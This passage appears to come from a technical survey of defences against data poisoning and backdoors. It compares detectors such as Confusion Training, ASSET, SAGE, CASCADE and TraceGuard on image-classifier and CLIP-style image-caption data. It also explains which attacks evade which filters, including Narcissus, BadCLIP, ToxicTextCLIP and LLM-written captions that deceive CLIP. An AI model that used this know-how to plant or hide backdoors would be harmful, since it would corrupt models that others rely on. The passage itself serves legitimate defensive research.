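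After the sixth round, the defender flags a sample if the proxy still predicts its given label and the class with that label is a suspected target. To find suspected targets, the defender fits one bell-shaped distribution to the features of all the samples in each class, then fits two separate ones, one to the samples whose given label the proxy still predicts and one to the rest. A class is a suspected target if the two distributions make its features more than twice as likely per sample, on average, as the single distribution does. The defender doesn't flag samples in other classes, even if the proxy still predicts their given labels.

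The whole procedure takes about twice as much computation as training one model. On CIFAR-10 it took 150 minutes, compared with 77 for an older detector that trains a model once and examines its features.

### A toy dataset with separate content and trigger

A simple model might score each of three classes, "dog", "cat" and "airplane", by adding a content score and a trigger score, then predict the class with the highest total. Suppose that after ordinary training, a picture's content gives 4 points to its true class and 0 to the others, while the trigger patch gives 8 points to "airplane". A patched dog then scores 4 for "dog" and 8 for "airplane", so the model predicts its false label.

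If we now add confusion batches with $\lambda=20$, and both batches contain equally many dogs, then 5% of the total weight on dogs without a patch is on the label "dog" and 47.5% is on each of the other two labels. With the usual logarithmic loss, the model minimises the loss by matching these proportions. If "cat" and "airplane" score 0, "dog" must score $\log(0.05/0.475)$, or about −2.25. The same happens to the correct labels for cats and airplanes.

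The confusion batches don't affect the trigger score, because none of their images has a patch. The only patched images are in the suspicious data with the label "airplane", so they can only raise the patch's score for "airplane". The table keeps this score at 8 for simplicity and ignores the small effect of the patched images on the content scores. Each pair of numbers gives the score for the sample's label, followed by the highest score for any other class.

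| Sample | Label | Ordinary training | With confusion batches | Fitted at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog | dog | 4, 0 | −2.25, 0 | No |
| Clean airplane | airplane | 4, 0 | −2.25, 0 | No |
| Patched dog | airplane | 8, 4 | 8, 0 | Yes |
| Patched airplane | airplane | 12, 0 | 5.75, 0 | Yes |
| Dog mislabelled by accident | cat | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | Tie |

The method finds the patched airplane even though its label is correct, which is an advantage over looking for wrong labels. It is not much use for finding accidental errors. The mislabelled dog has no trigger, so the proxy matches its label only by chance, about one time in nine with ten classes.

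Qi and colleagues prove a similar result for a two-class linear model with high-dimensional data, in which the trigger uses features that neither class needs. If training stops at a suitable point, the shares of poisoned samples missed and clean samples wrongly flagged are both exponentially small. In a deep network, the rules for content and trigger share parameters, so destroying one could damage the other. Support for using the method on deep networks therefore has to come from experiments.

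### Detection rates and the size of the clean set

Qi and colleagues tested the method against 14 types of attack on four datasets and compared it with 14 other defences, seven of which try to identify poisoned samples. For each attack, they used the smallest share of poisoned data that kept it effective, often 0.3% on CIFAR-10.

Against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, Confusion Training caught 96.0% to 100% of the poisoned samples and flagged 0.3% to 3.5% of the clean ones. Against nine attacks on traffic-sign data, it caught 94.2% to 100% of the poisoned samples and flagged at most 2.6% of the clean ones. After the model was retrained on the remaining data, no attack succeeded more than 3.7% of the time.

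The method did best relative to other detectors on attacks with cover samples. TaCT, a backdoor that works on only one source class, takes its cover samples from other classes. Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend use cover samples to keep poisoned images from forming a separate group. The table gives true positive rates, including those for SPECTRE, which uses statistics from clean data to better detect such groups.

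| Attack and dataset | STRIP | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaCT, CIFAR-10 | 50.7% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Adap-Patch, CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 0% | 77.8% | 96.0% |
| Adap-Blend, CIFAR-10 | 0.9% | 0% | 90.2% | 96.2% |
| TaCT, traffic signs | 35.9% | 99.5% | 0% | 98.5% |
| Adap-Patch, traffic signs | 3.0% | 0% | 0% | 94.2% |
| Adap-Blend, traffic signs | 2.6% | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |

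SPECTRE detects poison well on CIFAR-10 but less well on some other datasets. This is good evidence that the differences ordinary training leaves between poisoned and clean examples can disappear when the dataset changes.

The false positives are still a substantial problem on small datasets. At a false positive rate of 3.5% on CIFAR-10, the method discards about 1,740 clean images to remove roughly 144 poisoned ones. It also flagged 2.2% of CIFAR-10 when there was no poison, and accuracy after retraining was 92.2%, compared with 94.1% on the full set.

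The method gave better results on larger datasets. On ImageNet's 1.3 million images, it caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned images in three attacks and flagged only 0.1% of clean images. Qi and colleagues suggest that the proxy memorises clean samples less easily when there are more of them and the task is harder. On 600,000 Windows program files, the method caught at least 99.8% of the poisoned files in two attacks and flagged 3.0% of clean files.

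Reducing the reserved clean set from 2,000 images to 250 mainly increases the number of clean samples lost. On CIFAR-10, the false positive rate ranged from 2.0% to 21.4% depending on the attack. This is because 250 images don't cover the normal variety of each class, and the proxy can still fit clean images unlike them. The true positive rate stayed above 92% for every attack except Adap-Patch, where it fell to 84.3%. Accuracy after retraining was above 91%, and no attack succeeded more than 5.2% of the time. A developer with plenty of data might accept losing the extra clean samples.

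### ASSET: opposite objectives on trusted and suspicious data

In the toy dataset, the trigger is separate from the content. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is not true of some clean-label triggers. Its example is Narcissus, an attack that optimises a faint pattern until a network associates it with the target class as reliably as it does the class's natural features.

Suppose the trigger in the toy dataset is airplane features at twice their usual strength. An airplane picture with this trigger has three times the usual amount of those features, so it scores 12 for "airplane" after ordinary training. With confusion batches, each unit contributes −2.25, so the picture scores −6.75 for "airplane" and 0 for the other classes. The random labels have destroyed both the backdoor and the ordinary rule, so the proxy no longer fits the poisoned sample and the defender keeps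 it.

ASSET drops the wrong labels and trains a detector to respond differently to trusted and suspicious data. Its basic measure is the variance of the detector's scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$ for the $K$ classes:

$$V(x)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(z_i(x)-\bar z(x)\big)^2,$$

where $\bar z(x)$ is their average. Scores of 3, 3 and 3 have a variance of 0, and scores of 9, 0 and 0 have a variance of 18. The detector should produce low variance on the trusted set $D_b$ and high variance on the suspicious set $D$:

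$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{x\in D_b}V(x)-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}V(x).$$

Training alternates between a step that lowers the variance on a trusted batch and a step that raises it on a suspicious batch. The two steps roughly cancel for clean samples in the suspicious set, because these resemble the trusted ones. Nothing in the trusted set resembles the poisoned samples, so their variance keeps growing. The method needs no labels, but when the suspicious data have them, Pan and colleagues raise the ordinary prediction loss in the second step instead, because it works faster. ASSET doesn't optimise any inputs, so it uses no adversarial examples in the strict sense.

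This simple version fails when poison is rare, because the second step responds almost entirely to clean samples. It also fails when an attack takes many epochs to learn, because by then the detector has memorised which samples belong to which set and gives high variance to both clean and poisoned samples in the suspicious set.

Pan and colleagues therefore add an inner loop that selects the samples most likely to be poisoned in each suspicious batch. They first train an ordinary model on the suspicious data, then train a small network on that model's outputs to predict 0 for trusted samples and 1 for suspicious ones. Clean samples in the suspicious data resemble trusted samples but have the opposite label, so the network gives its most confident 1s mainly to poisoned samples. Only the samples with these highest scores go into the step that raises the variance or loss. On CIFAR-10 with a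 small patch on 5% of the images, the inner loop increased the true positive rate from 39.0% to 99.5%.

### Supervised, self-supervised and transfer learning

Pan and colleagues compared the two methods using 1,000 trusted images for each. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, with the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate. Supervised learning here means training a network from scratch on labelled images.

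| Type of training | Attack and share poisoned | Confusion Training | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Small patch, 5% | 99.0%, 3.7% | 99.5%, 0.6% |
| Supervised | Slight warping (WaNet), 10% | 95.8%, 2.6% | 90.7%, 8.1% |
| Supervised | Narcissus, 0.05% | 0%, 5.5% | 92.0%, 0.3% |
| Self-supervised | Hidden frequency pattern, 1% | Not applicable | 97.4%, 0.7% |
| Transfer, all layers | Small patch, 20% | 94.6%, 10.4% | 98.7%, 1.0% |
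| Transfer, last layer | Picture blended in, 20% | 0%, 0% | 99.2%, 0.1% |

In the Narcissus test, the attacker poisoned only 25 images. ASSET caught 23 of them and wrongly flagged about 170 clean images, and the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 9.7%. Confusion Training caught none of the 25. It had caught 24 of 25 images with a patch and 23 of 25 with a blended picture, so the small number of poisoned images is probably not the reason it failed here. This failure supports the objection about entangled triggers.

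Confusion Training also missed many poisoned images when a very large share of the data was poisoned. When 20% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned with blended pictures, it missed 3,659 of the 10,000 poisoned images, and at 50% it missed all 25,000. In ten tests with between 0.05% and 50% of the data poisoned, ASSET never missed more than 17. Pan and colleagues suspect that Confusion Training's settings suit only small shares, and Qi and colleagues had tested nothing above 10%. Few attackers could poison a fifth of a dataset, so this weakness seems less important than the one against Narcissus.

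In self-supervised learning, a developer trains a network on unlabelled images, for example by teaching it to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture, and then trains the last layer on a small labelled set. Confusion Training needs labels, so it can't find backdoors that an attacker plants in the unlabelled images. ASSET caught 97.4% of the images with the hidden frequency pattern, compared with 73.4% for the best of the adapted detectors, and cut the attack success rate from 81.4% to 2.5%. Across three attacks, four self-supervised methods and two datasets, it caught between 88.6% and 98.8% of the poison. Two of those attacks hardly worked even without a defence, so the results on the frequency pattern matter most.

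In transfer learning, a developer takes a network already trained on other data and fine-tunes all of it or only its last layer. Poisoned samples are harder to tell from clean ones here because the backdoor did not shape the network's existing features. With last-layer fine-tuning, Confusion Training missed every blended picture on CIFAR-10 but caught 98.7% of them on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. ASSET caught at least 90.8% of the poison in each of the eight transfer tests.

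Pan and colleagues ran one test on text, in which the attacker added the string "cf mn bb tq" to 10% of a set of film reviews. ASSET detected all the poisoned reviews and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones.

### How clean the trusted set has to be

Both methods depend on the trusted set being clean. If an attacker got patched images into it, Confusion Training would give them random labels too. In the toy dataset, this would lower the patch's score for "airplane", and the proxy would unlearn the backdoor it is supposed to reveal. ASSET would apply both training steps to poisoned images in the trusted set, as it does to clean images. Pan and colleagues found that ten poisoned samples in a trusted set of 1,000 made detection ineffective.

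Checking images by eye doesn't reliably prevent this. *SAGE* cites experiments by Zeng and colleagues in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had altered pixels but unchanged labels. In the same work, five defences that use trusted data failed when less than 1% of that data was poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 made one of them perform worse than a random baseline.

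A defender could take new photographs, as Qi and colleagues suggest, but these may differ from the training data in other ways. Qi's and Pan's teams both drew their trusted images from each dataset's own test set, a closer match than most defenders could expect. Pan and colleagues also tested ASSET on CIFAR-10 using trusted images from other datasets. It caught 98.6% of the patched images with trusted images from CIFAR-100, which have the same size and style but different subjects, and 87.3% with images from STL-10. With traffic signs, it caught none of the poison and flagged every clean image. The number of trusted images mattered much less, since ten well-matched ones were enough to catch 98.2%.

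*SAGE* deals with the problem by using verified examples of *both* clean and poisoned images. Its features come from a network trained on a separate dataset. Each suspicious image gets the score

$$\frac{\sum_j g_j\,e^{\tau s_j}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}},$$

where $s_j$ is its similarity to verified example $j$, $g_j$ is 1 if that example is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest examples count. With $\tau=5$, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to one poisoned example and 0.5 to each of two clean ones scores about 0.79. On CIFAR-10, this found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of three clean-label attacks without triggers, while discarding less than 2% of the data. The defender no longer has to assume that everything in the small set is clean, but someone has to find and verify a few poisoned samples first.

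### Poison that depends on content

Qi and colleagues tested another attack that, like Narcissus, links the trigger to the content. It moves each triggered image to the next class in the list, so a model has to recognise the content to give the intended label. Confusion Training still caught 86.6% of the poisoned images, and the attack succeeded 5.7% of the time after retraining, although the toy model suggests that confusion batches would ruin this backdoor. When the trigger was a rotation of the image, which adds no pattern, the figures were 83.6% and 7.2%. Qi and colleagues suggest that poisoned images differ enough from clean ones for the network to keep fitting them separately. A link between trigger and content therefore seems to weaken the method without always defeating it.

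ASSET needs only a difference between poisoned and clean samples, however the model learns it. Pan and colleagues support this with a classical result in statistics. When clean and poisoned samples are equally common, the lowest possible error rate for any detector is

$$\tfrac12\big(1-\|P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{poison}}\|_{TV}\big),$$

where the total variation distance inside the brackets is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If poisoned samples never occur naturally, a perfect detector therefore exists. The result doesn't show that ASSET's training will find it.

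The label-only backdoor that Dey and Islam studied does not meet the condition, because its images are ordinary photographs. A version of ASSET that ignores labels would have nothing to detect. Confusion Training would probably work poorly too, since the proxy would have no trigger to keep using. Neither team tested such an attack.

### From the proxy to the final model

The proxy has to learn the backdoor before either method can work, and some networks make unreliable proxies. Qi and colleagues found that ResNet-18 and the small network MobileNetV2 worked consistently in Confusion Training, while VGG16 and DenseNet121 often failed, even with settings tuned for each. They think those two are too hard to train with such an unstable procedure. A defender therefore can't simply use the final model's architecture for the proxy.

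The final model can be very different from the one used for filtering, because the defender passes on only the filtered data. Qi and colleagues cleaned ImageNet with ResNet-18 and then trained ViT-B/16, a much larger network of another type. It reached about 81% accuracy, and all three attacks had a 0% success rate. They trained it only once per attack. The filter also missed at most about 65 of 13,000 poisoned images, so the test doesn't show how well a large model would resist the attacks if the filter missed more.

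A few missed samples can be enough for an attack to succeed when the final model learns the backdoor easily. When Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer on STL-10, Confusion Training caught 98.7% of the blended pictures, but the attack still succeeded 90.2% of the time after they retrained on the filtered data. ASSET caught 99.6%, and the success rate fell to 1.4%.

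## Mismatch and imbalance between images and their text

Most of the methods so far assume that every training sample belongs to one of a fixed list of classes. Much of the data scraped from the web has captions instead, as in LAION-400M. An attacker can plant a backdoor in such data by adding a trigger to photographs of deer and replacing their captions with "an image of a cat". A caption also helps the defender, because it usually gives more to compare with the image than a class label does.

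Many detectors make this comparison with CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training makes the embeddings of an image and its caption more similar. The cosine similarity of two embeddings lies between −1 and 1, and the similarity between an image and its caption is called the CLIPScore.

Cross-modal mismatch means an image and its caption disagree, as when a photograph of a deer has a caption about a cat. Cross-modal imbalance means a pair fits its neighbours well in one modality and poorly in the other. A photograph of a deer in a snowy wood with the caption "a quiet winter morning" has no mismatch, but it may show imbalance if the most similar photographs in the dataset have captions about deer. A defender can check each pair for mismatch on its own, but needs the rest of the dataset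 to check for imbalance.

"Imbalance" has no settled meaning. It can also mean that one modality dominates a model's output, for example when a model answers a question about a picture from the wording of the question alone. That is a property of a model rather than of a training pair, and none of the detectors below measures it. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, developed the most thorough detector based on neighbours, but they call its measurements "pathway features" rather than "imbalance".

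### Comparing the caption with the image

The simplest way to remove mismatched image-caption pairs is to delete those with a low CLIPScore. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, found that the scores of clean and poisoned pairs overlap too much for any single cut-off to work well. Their method, CASCADE, therefore compares how well the supplied caption and a caption generated from the image each fit the image.

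To generate that caption, they take a small network from an existing captioning model and use it to turn the image's embedding into a text embedding. The method needs only this embedding, so it never writes the caption out in words. If $x$ is the embedding of the image, $t$ that of the supplied caption and $\hat t$ the generated one, the mismatch score is

$$\Delta=\big|\cos(x,\hat t)-\cos(x,t)\big|.$$

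Suppose a photograph of a deer has a similarity of 0.32 to its generated caption and 0.14 to its given caption, "an image of a cat". The mismatch score is the difference, 0.18, which is suspicious. If the given caption were true and had a similarity of 0.30, the score would be only 0.02. The generated caption matters most for images that have low CLIP similarity to any text. An abstract picture might have a similarity of 0.20 to its generated caption and 0.19 to its true one. A CLIPScore cut-off of 0.2 would delete this correctly captioned image, even though its mismatch score is only 0.01.

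The first stage sorts the pairs into three groups. Chen, Li and colleagues fit three overlapping bell curves to the mismatch scores and clear any pair that belongs to the lowest curve with a probability above 80%. They presume the 100 pairs with the highest scores are poisoned. The rest remain undecided.

The second stage ignores the images and compares captions with one another. It assumes that poisoned captions resemble each other because they all name the attacker's target. For each undecided caption $t$, the defender computes

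$$A(t)=1-\frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\cos(t,t_j),\qquad p(t)=\frac{1+\#\{j:A_j\ge A(t)\}}{101},$$

where $t_1,\dots,t_{100}$ are the presumed poisoned captions and $A_j$ is the score of caption $j$ against the other 99. A caption unlike the poisoned ones gets a high $A$ and a low $p$. The defender clears the pair if $p$ is at most a chosen level $\epsilon$ and deletes it otherwise. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and a caption scores 0.30. If three of the 100 reference captions score at least 0.30, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04, and the defender clears the pair. If 40 of them do, $p$ is about 0.41 and the defender deletes it.

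This method also uses conformal prediction, but its null hypothesis is that the pair is poisoned. If a poisoned caption is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, the defender clears it with a probability of at most $\epsilon$. The bound does not limit how many clean pairs the defender deletes, whereas the method of Lin and colleagues limits how many clean samples the defender flags by mistake.

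The condition holds only approximately. The reference captions come from the 100 pairs with the largest mismatch, so they aren't a random sample of the poison. In tests on eight attacks, 2% to 8% of the reference captions were clean. The bound also doesn't cover poisoned pairs that the first stage has already cleared.

The method works well on standard attacks. Chen, Li and colleagues tested nine attacks on CC3M, a collection of about 3.3 million captioned images from the web, with 0.5% of the data poisoned. To catch every poisoned pair, CASCADE had to flag 5.8% of the clean ones on average. The best competing detector, which looks for unusually sparse neighbourhoods, had to flag 7.9%, and CLIPScore 45.8%. CLIPScore still ranks most of the poison correctly (its average AUROC was 0.961), but a few well-matched poisoned pairs push the necessary cut-off very high. At this poison rate, even CASCADE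 would delete 11 or 12 clean pairs for every poisoned one if it had to catch them all.

Training on the pairs that CASCADE cleared reduced the average attack success rate to 0.12%, from 80.4% without a defence. Accuracy on ImageNet was 58.2%, compared with 59.7% after training on clean data. Detection added about 12 minutes to the training time.

When Chen, Li and colleagues trained only on the pairs cleared by the first stage, BadCLIP, an attack that optimises its trigger against CLIP's embeddings, succeeded 89.3% of the time. Including the second stage reduced this to 0.26%, which is hard to explain because the second stage, as they write the algorithm, only adds pairs to the cleared set. Perhaps the many clean pairs it adds dilute the remaining poison.

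### Asking a vision-language model, or starting from synthetic images

A defender can also use VDC (Versatile Data Cleanser, 2024), which prompts a vision-language model with questions about each image and compares the answers with the supplied text. When Li and colleagues tested it on 19 attacks, it caught 46.9% of the poisoned pairs on average and flagged 23.0% of the clean ones. It caught 98.4% of the poison in an attack that adds a patch to images and replaces their captions. It caught none in MP-Nav, whose pairs look plausible, because the model's answers will agree with a poisoned caption that reasonably describes its image.

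General-purpose models also make mistakes on specialised images. In *MISF*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) flagged a sample whenever the output of BLIP, a vision-language model, did not match its label. On satellite photographs and pictures of cat and dog breeds, this caught at least 94% of wrong labels but also flagged about half of the correct ones.

Their own method starts with synthetic images and gradually adapts a classifier to the data. It works on images with class labels, so the mismatch is between an image and its class name. The defender asks ChatGPT for ten descriptions of each class and has an image generator make 50 pictures from each description. The defender then adds a small set of verified images, trains a classifier on the mixture and runs it on the suspicious data.

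The classifier accepts a sample if it predicts the given label and its probabilities have a Gini impurity, $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, below 0.5. When the label matches, it accepts a sample with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which have an impurity of 0.34, but not one with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which have an impurity of 0.56. The defender retrains the classifier on the accepted samples and repeats the process until the classifier has become less certain about more than half of the samples it accepted earlier. The defender treats any sample that the classifier never accepts as faulty.

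The method can find backdoors because the first classifier wasn't trained on the trigger, so it should still classify a patched image of a dog as a dog, which contradicts the label "airplane". With 10% of the data poisoned, the method caught 99.3% to 99.8% of the poisoned images in four attacks on the two datasets and flagged 3.3% to 4.9% of the clean ones. With 20% of the labels wrong and no triggers, it caught at least 98.1% of the errors and flagged 6.2% to 7.1% of the correct labels.

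The synthetic images matter less to these results than the design suggests. Starting from only the verified images, the method still caught at least 98.0% of the wrong labels and flagged 5.1% to 8.9% of the correct ones. With only synthetic images, it caught at least 96.0% and flagged 5.0% to 10.9%. Synthetic images are most useful to a defender who has no clean data, a common problem for methods that train on deliberately wrong labels, but the defender still has to trust the image generator. The method also works only if the attacker has changed the label, and Chen, Zhao and colleagues leave faults with unchanged labels to future work.

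### Captions that deceive CLIP

Many mismatch detectors rely on CLIP giving a true caption a higher similarity than a false one. Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?*, used language models to write false captions that CLIP scores higher than the true ones. In one example, a picture shows a baby on a bed reaching for the keys of a laptop. CLIP gave the true caption a similarity of 0.34, but gave 0.37 to a version in which the baby is "accidentally typing an email". It also scored a caption in which a bed is sitting on a baby higher than the true one.

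Ahn and colleagues count a caption as deceptive only if it meets four conditions:

- CLIP gives it a higher similarity to the image than it gives the true caption.
- It does not follow from the true caption, according to several models that judge whether one sentence implies another. This rules out paraphrases.
- The number of words inserted, deleted or replaced is less than half the average caption length in the dataset.
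- It follows the instructions given to the language model and avoids trivial tricks such as adding "not".

The email caption changes four words, which is within that dataset's limit of about 5.2. The language model can propose several captions, and a filter picks the most effective one. This search uses CLIP's embeddings but not its gradients. The resulting captions are adversarial examples in the strict sense.

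Such a caption would probably get past a CLIPScore filter, because it scores higher than the true caption. It could also get past the first stage of CASCADE. If the generated caption for the baby had a similarity of 0.35, the mismatch score would be 0.01 for the true caption and 0.02 for the false one. Questioning a vision-language model might expose the error, but only if a question is about what the baby is doing.

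Ahn and colleagues wrote these captions to expose weaknesses in encoders, not to poison training data. An attacker would need many false captions that all teach the model the same thing, which makes repetition likely. Even without that requirement, language models tended to overuse a few words such as "vintage", so Ahn and colleagues had to select for variety. A defender may notice such repetition by comparing pairs with one another instead of checking each pair alone.

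### What poisoned pairs have in common

Li and colleagues argue that an attacker can make each poisoned pair look normal but can't easily hide what the pairs do together. A small number of them must change a model that learns from a much larger number of clean pairs. Let $J$ measure how strongly the trained model shows the attacker's behaviour, and let $z$ be a pattern that some of the poisoned pairs share, such as a trigger or a target phrase. To a first approximation, those pairs contribute to $J$ in proportion to

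$$I(z)=-p_z\,\langle\nabla J,\bar g_z\rangle,$$

where $p_z$ is the share of poisoned pairs with the pattern and $\bar g_z$ is their average training gradient. The minus sign is there because training moves *against* the gradient. The contribution is large only if the pattern is common enough among the poisoned pairs and their gradients reinforce one another instead of cancelling out.

For a linear layer in the network, the agreement between the gradients of two pairs is a product of two parts:

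$$\langle g_i,g_j\rangle=\langle h_i,h_j\rangle\,\langle\delta_i,\delta_j\rangle .$$

Here $h$ is the layer's input for a pair and $\delta$ is the gradient at its output. Two poisoned pairs therefore reinforce each other if the model represents them similarly and both push its output in the same direction. A defender who has not trained the final model can't compute these quantities, and wouldn't know which pairs to compute them for. TraceGuard instead looks for signs of them in the embeddings from a fixed copy of CLIP. The derivation gives a reason to look for these signs, but it doesn't prove that they will be visible in these embeddings.

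### Six measurements of a pair and its neighbours

Neighbour support measures whether pairs that are close in one modality are also close in the other. For pair $i$, with image embedding $x_i$ and text embedding $y_i$, the defender finds the ten pairs with the most similar images and averages the similarity between their captions and the caption of pair $i$:

$$S_{x\to y}(i)=\frac1{10}\sum_{j\in N_x(i)}\cos(y_i,y_j).$$

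The second measurement, $S_{y\to x}$, takes the ten captions most similar to the original caption and compares their images with the original image. If a photograph of a deer has a caption about a cat, the nearest images probably show deer and have captions about deer, so $S_{x\to y}$ is low. The nearest captions are about cats and belong to pictures of cats, so $S_{y\to x}$ is also low.

The support gap compares these numbers with how close the neighbours are in the modality used to find them. If $\rho_x$ is the average image similarity to the ten nearest images and $\rho_y$ the average text similarity to the ten nearest captions, the gap is

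$$G(i)=\max\{\rho_x-S_{x\to y},\;\rho_y-S_{y\to x}\}.$$

If a pair has an image similarity of 0.8 with a cross-support of 0.3, and a text similarity of 0.9 with a cross-support of 0.2, the gaps are $0.8-0.3=0.5$ and $0.9-0.2=0.7$. The defender keeps the larger gap, 0.7.

Neighbour disagreement follows two routes through the dataset. One goes from the pair to a neighbour by image and then to a neighbour of *that* pair by text. The other takes the same two steps in the opposite order. If row $i$ of the matrix $P_x$ spreads a total weight of 1 over the nearest images of pair $i$, and $P_y$ does the same for captions, the measurement is

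$$D(i)=\big\|(P_xP_y)_{i,:}-(P_yP_x)_{i,:}\big\|_2 .$$

Suppose each pair has only one neighbour in each modality. The image-first route from the deer with the cat caption leads to another deer photograph and then, through that photograph's caption, to another pair about deer. The text-first route leads to a pair about cats and then to another cat photograph. The routes end at different pairs, so $D$ is $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. $D$ would be zero if they ended at the same pair. Clean pairs rarely score exactly zero, because the two routes can end at different pictures of the same subject.

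Span frequency measures how often a caption's most common short phrase appears across the dataset's captions. If 300 of 100,000 captions contain "golden umbrella", that phrase has a frequency of 0.3%. But if a caption with this phrase also contains "a photo of", which appears in 10% of captions, the caption's span frequency is 10% and doesn't reveal the rarer phrase. A later step therefore looks for phrases that are common among suspicious pairs but uncommon overall.

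Span erasure removes one phrase at a time from the caption, recomputes the support $S_{x\to y}$ with the same neighbours, and keeps the largest increase. If "a deer in the snow, golden umbrella" has a support of 0.45 and removing "golden umbrella" raises it to 0.70, the gain is 0.25.

Of the six measurements, only span erasure alters a sample, and none needs an adversarial attack.

Li and colleagues weakened five attacks without changing the number of poisoned pairs, to test whether the measurements follow the strength of an attack. The stronger the attack, the further the poisoned pairs were from the clean ones on these measurements. At a false positive rate of 5%, neighbour disagreement detected 90% of the pairs from Shadowcast, which uses plausible pairs to train a model to confuse one concept with another. Span frequency detected every pair in a backdoor triggered by an ordinary word,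 but the best single measurement for BadCLIP detected only 28%.

### Agreement among rankings

No single measurement works for every attack, so TraceGuard ranks all the pairs on each measurement and combines the ranks into five lists. The first combines neighbour support in both directions. The second uses the higher of a pair's ranks on span erasure and span frequency, and the third does the same with span erasure and the support gap. The fourth uses neighbour disagreement alone, and the fifth uses each pair's highest rank on any measurement. TraceGuard then scores each pair from 0 to 5 by counting the lists in which it ranks in the top 10%.

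It then picks one list, preferring one whose top pairs also rank highly on the others, and chooses a cutoff for it. For each of several fractions $p$ between 1% and 70%, it computes the contrast $c$, which is the average count among the top fraction $p$ of pairs minus the average count among the rest. It uses the fraction that maximises $p(c-2)$ as the cutoff, provided that $c$ is at least 1.

The average count across the dataset is always about 0.5, because the top of each of the five lists contains 10% of the pairs. Suppose the top 5% of pairs have an average count of 4. The rest then average about 0.32, so the contrast is 3.68 and the formula gives $0.05\times1.68=0.084$. If the top 10% average 3, the contrast is 2.78 and the formula gives 0.078. TraceGuard selects 5% here, because extending the cut to 10% would add too many pairs that are at the top of few lists.

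The last step can replace this initial set. TraceGuard looks for phrases that recur in the set but are rare in the dataset, and forms a new set from every pair in the dataset that contains one of them. If there is no such phrase, it looks for a small group with the highest values of one of the measurements and a sharp drop just below it. It removes the new set with the largest contrast, or the initial set if no new one qualifies. For MP-Nav, the initial set contained 5.0% of the poisoned pairs and 20.1% of the clean ones. The final set contained all of the poisoned pairs and 4.4% of the clean ones.

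### Results on 19 attacks

Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard on 19 attack configurations, some against CLIP-like models and others against models that write captions or answer questions about images. On average, it removed 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones, or about 5,400 clean pairs in a dataset of 100,000. The table shows some of the results, giving the share of poisoned pairs removed and then the share of clean pairs.

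| Attack | CLIPScore | VDC | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the image, caption replaced | 97.4%, 4.6% | 98.4%, 31.0% | 100%, 4.5% |
| Altered text only (ToxicTextCLIP) | 93.7%, 4.1% | 93.8%, 31.1% | 91.3%, 4.1% |
| Ordinary word as trigger, with faint image changes | 9.1%, 4.8% | 74.7%, 65.5% | 100%, 5.3% |
| Natural concept as trigger | 7.9%, 4.9% | 14.8%, 10.0% | 100%, 0% |
| Plausible pairs (Shadowcast) | 0%, 5.2% | 14.0%, 23.4% | 100%, 7.4% |
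| Plausible pairs (MP-Nav) | 0%, 5.1% | 0%, 23.4% | 100%, 4.4% |
| Average of all 19 | 36.5%, 4.6% | 46.9%, 23.0% | 98.4%, 5.4% |

CLIPScore detects poisoned pairs well when the caption contradicts the image, but fails when the pair is plausible. As with STRIP, its results on the same attack can vary a lot between experiments. It caught 97.7% of BadCLIP's pairs in this comparison, but only 2% in the experiment with weakened attacks, at a similar false positive rate. Li and colleagues did not include CASCADE in the comparison.

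After models were trained on the filtered data, the measure of attack success was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations and at most 10% in 17. These improvements depended on which pairs TraceGuard removed. BadCLIP++, a stealthier version of BadCLIP, succeeded 4.2% of the time after filtering and 88.8% of the time after Li and colleagues removed the same number of pairs at random. The method of combining the six rankings also mattered. When they averaged the rankings instead and again removed the same number of pairs, attacks succeeded 24% to 100% of the time in five tests, compared with at most 3.2% for the full method.

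TraceGuard's most serious failure was against ToxicTextCLIP. It removed 91.3% of the poisoned pairs, yet the attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time, slightly more than the 93.1% without a defence. In a separate test, removing every poisoned pair reduced the success rate to 1.6%, so the few pairs that TraceGuard missed were enough to keep the attack working.

After TraceGuard removed poisoned pairs and some clean ones, accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by 18.8 points for Shadowcast and 14.2 for MP-Nav. Accuracy was no better when Li and colleagues removed only the poisoned pairs, so the model had apparently also been learning something useful for the task from the poisoned pairs in these two datasets.

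### Clean pairs that look suspicious

TraceGuard always removes some pairs, because its starting set is the top 1% even when no group of pairs stands out. On datasets without any poison, it removed between 5% and 10% of the pairs when they all came from one source, and 20% when Li and colleagues mixed four sources in equal parts. In the mixture, it removed 41.4% of the pairs from CC3M but only 5.7% of those from one part of COCO, another collection of captioned images. When CC3M was the only source, TraceGuard removed 5.0% of its pairs, so the surrounding data can affect whether a pair is removed.

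TraceGuard can wrongly remove clean pairs even when several measurements agree. It removed 43.5% of the clean CC3M pairs that were in the top 10% on at least three of the six measurements.

CASCADE could have a similar problem, because it treats 100 pairs as poisoned whatever the dataset contains. If those pairs were clean, the second stage would keep deleting captions that resemble them. Chen, Li and colleagues simulated part of this by mixing clean pairs into the reference set. AUROC stayed above 0.87 when 80% of the 50 reference pairs were clean. They report no test on a dataset without poison.

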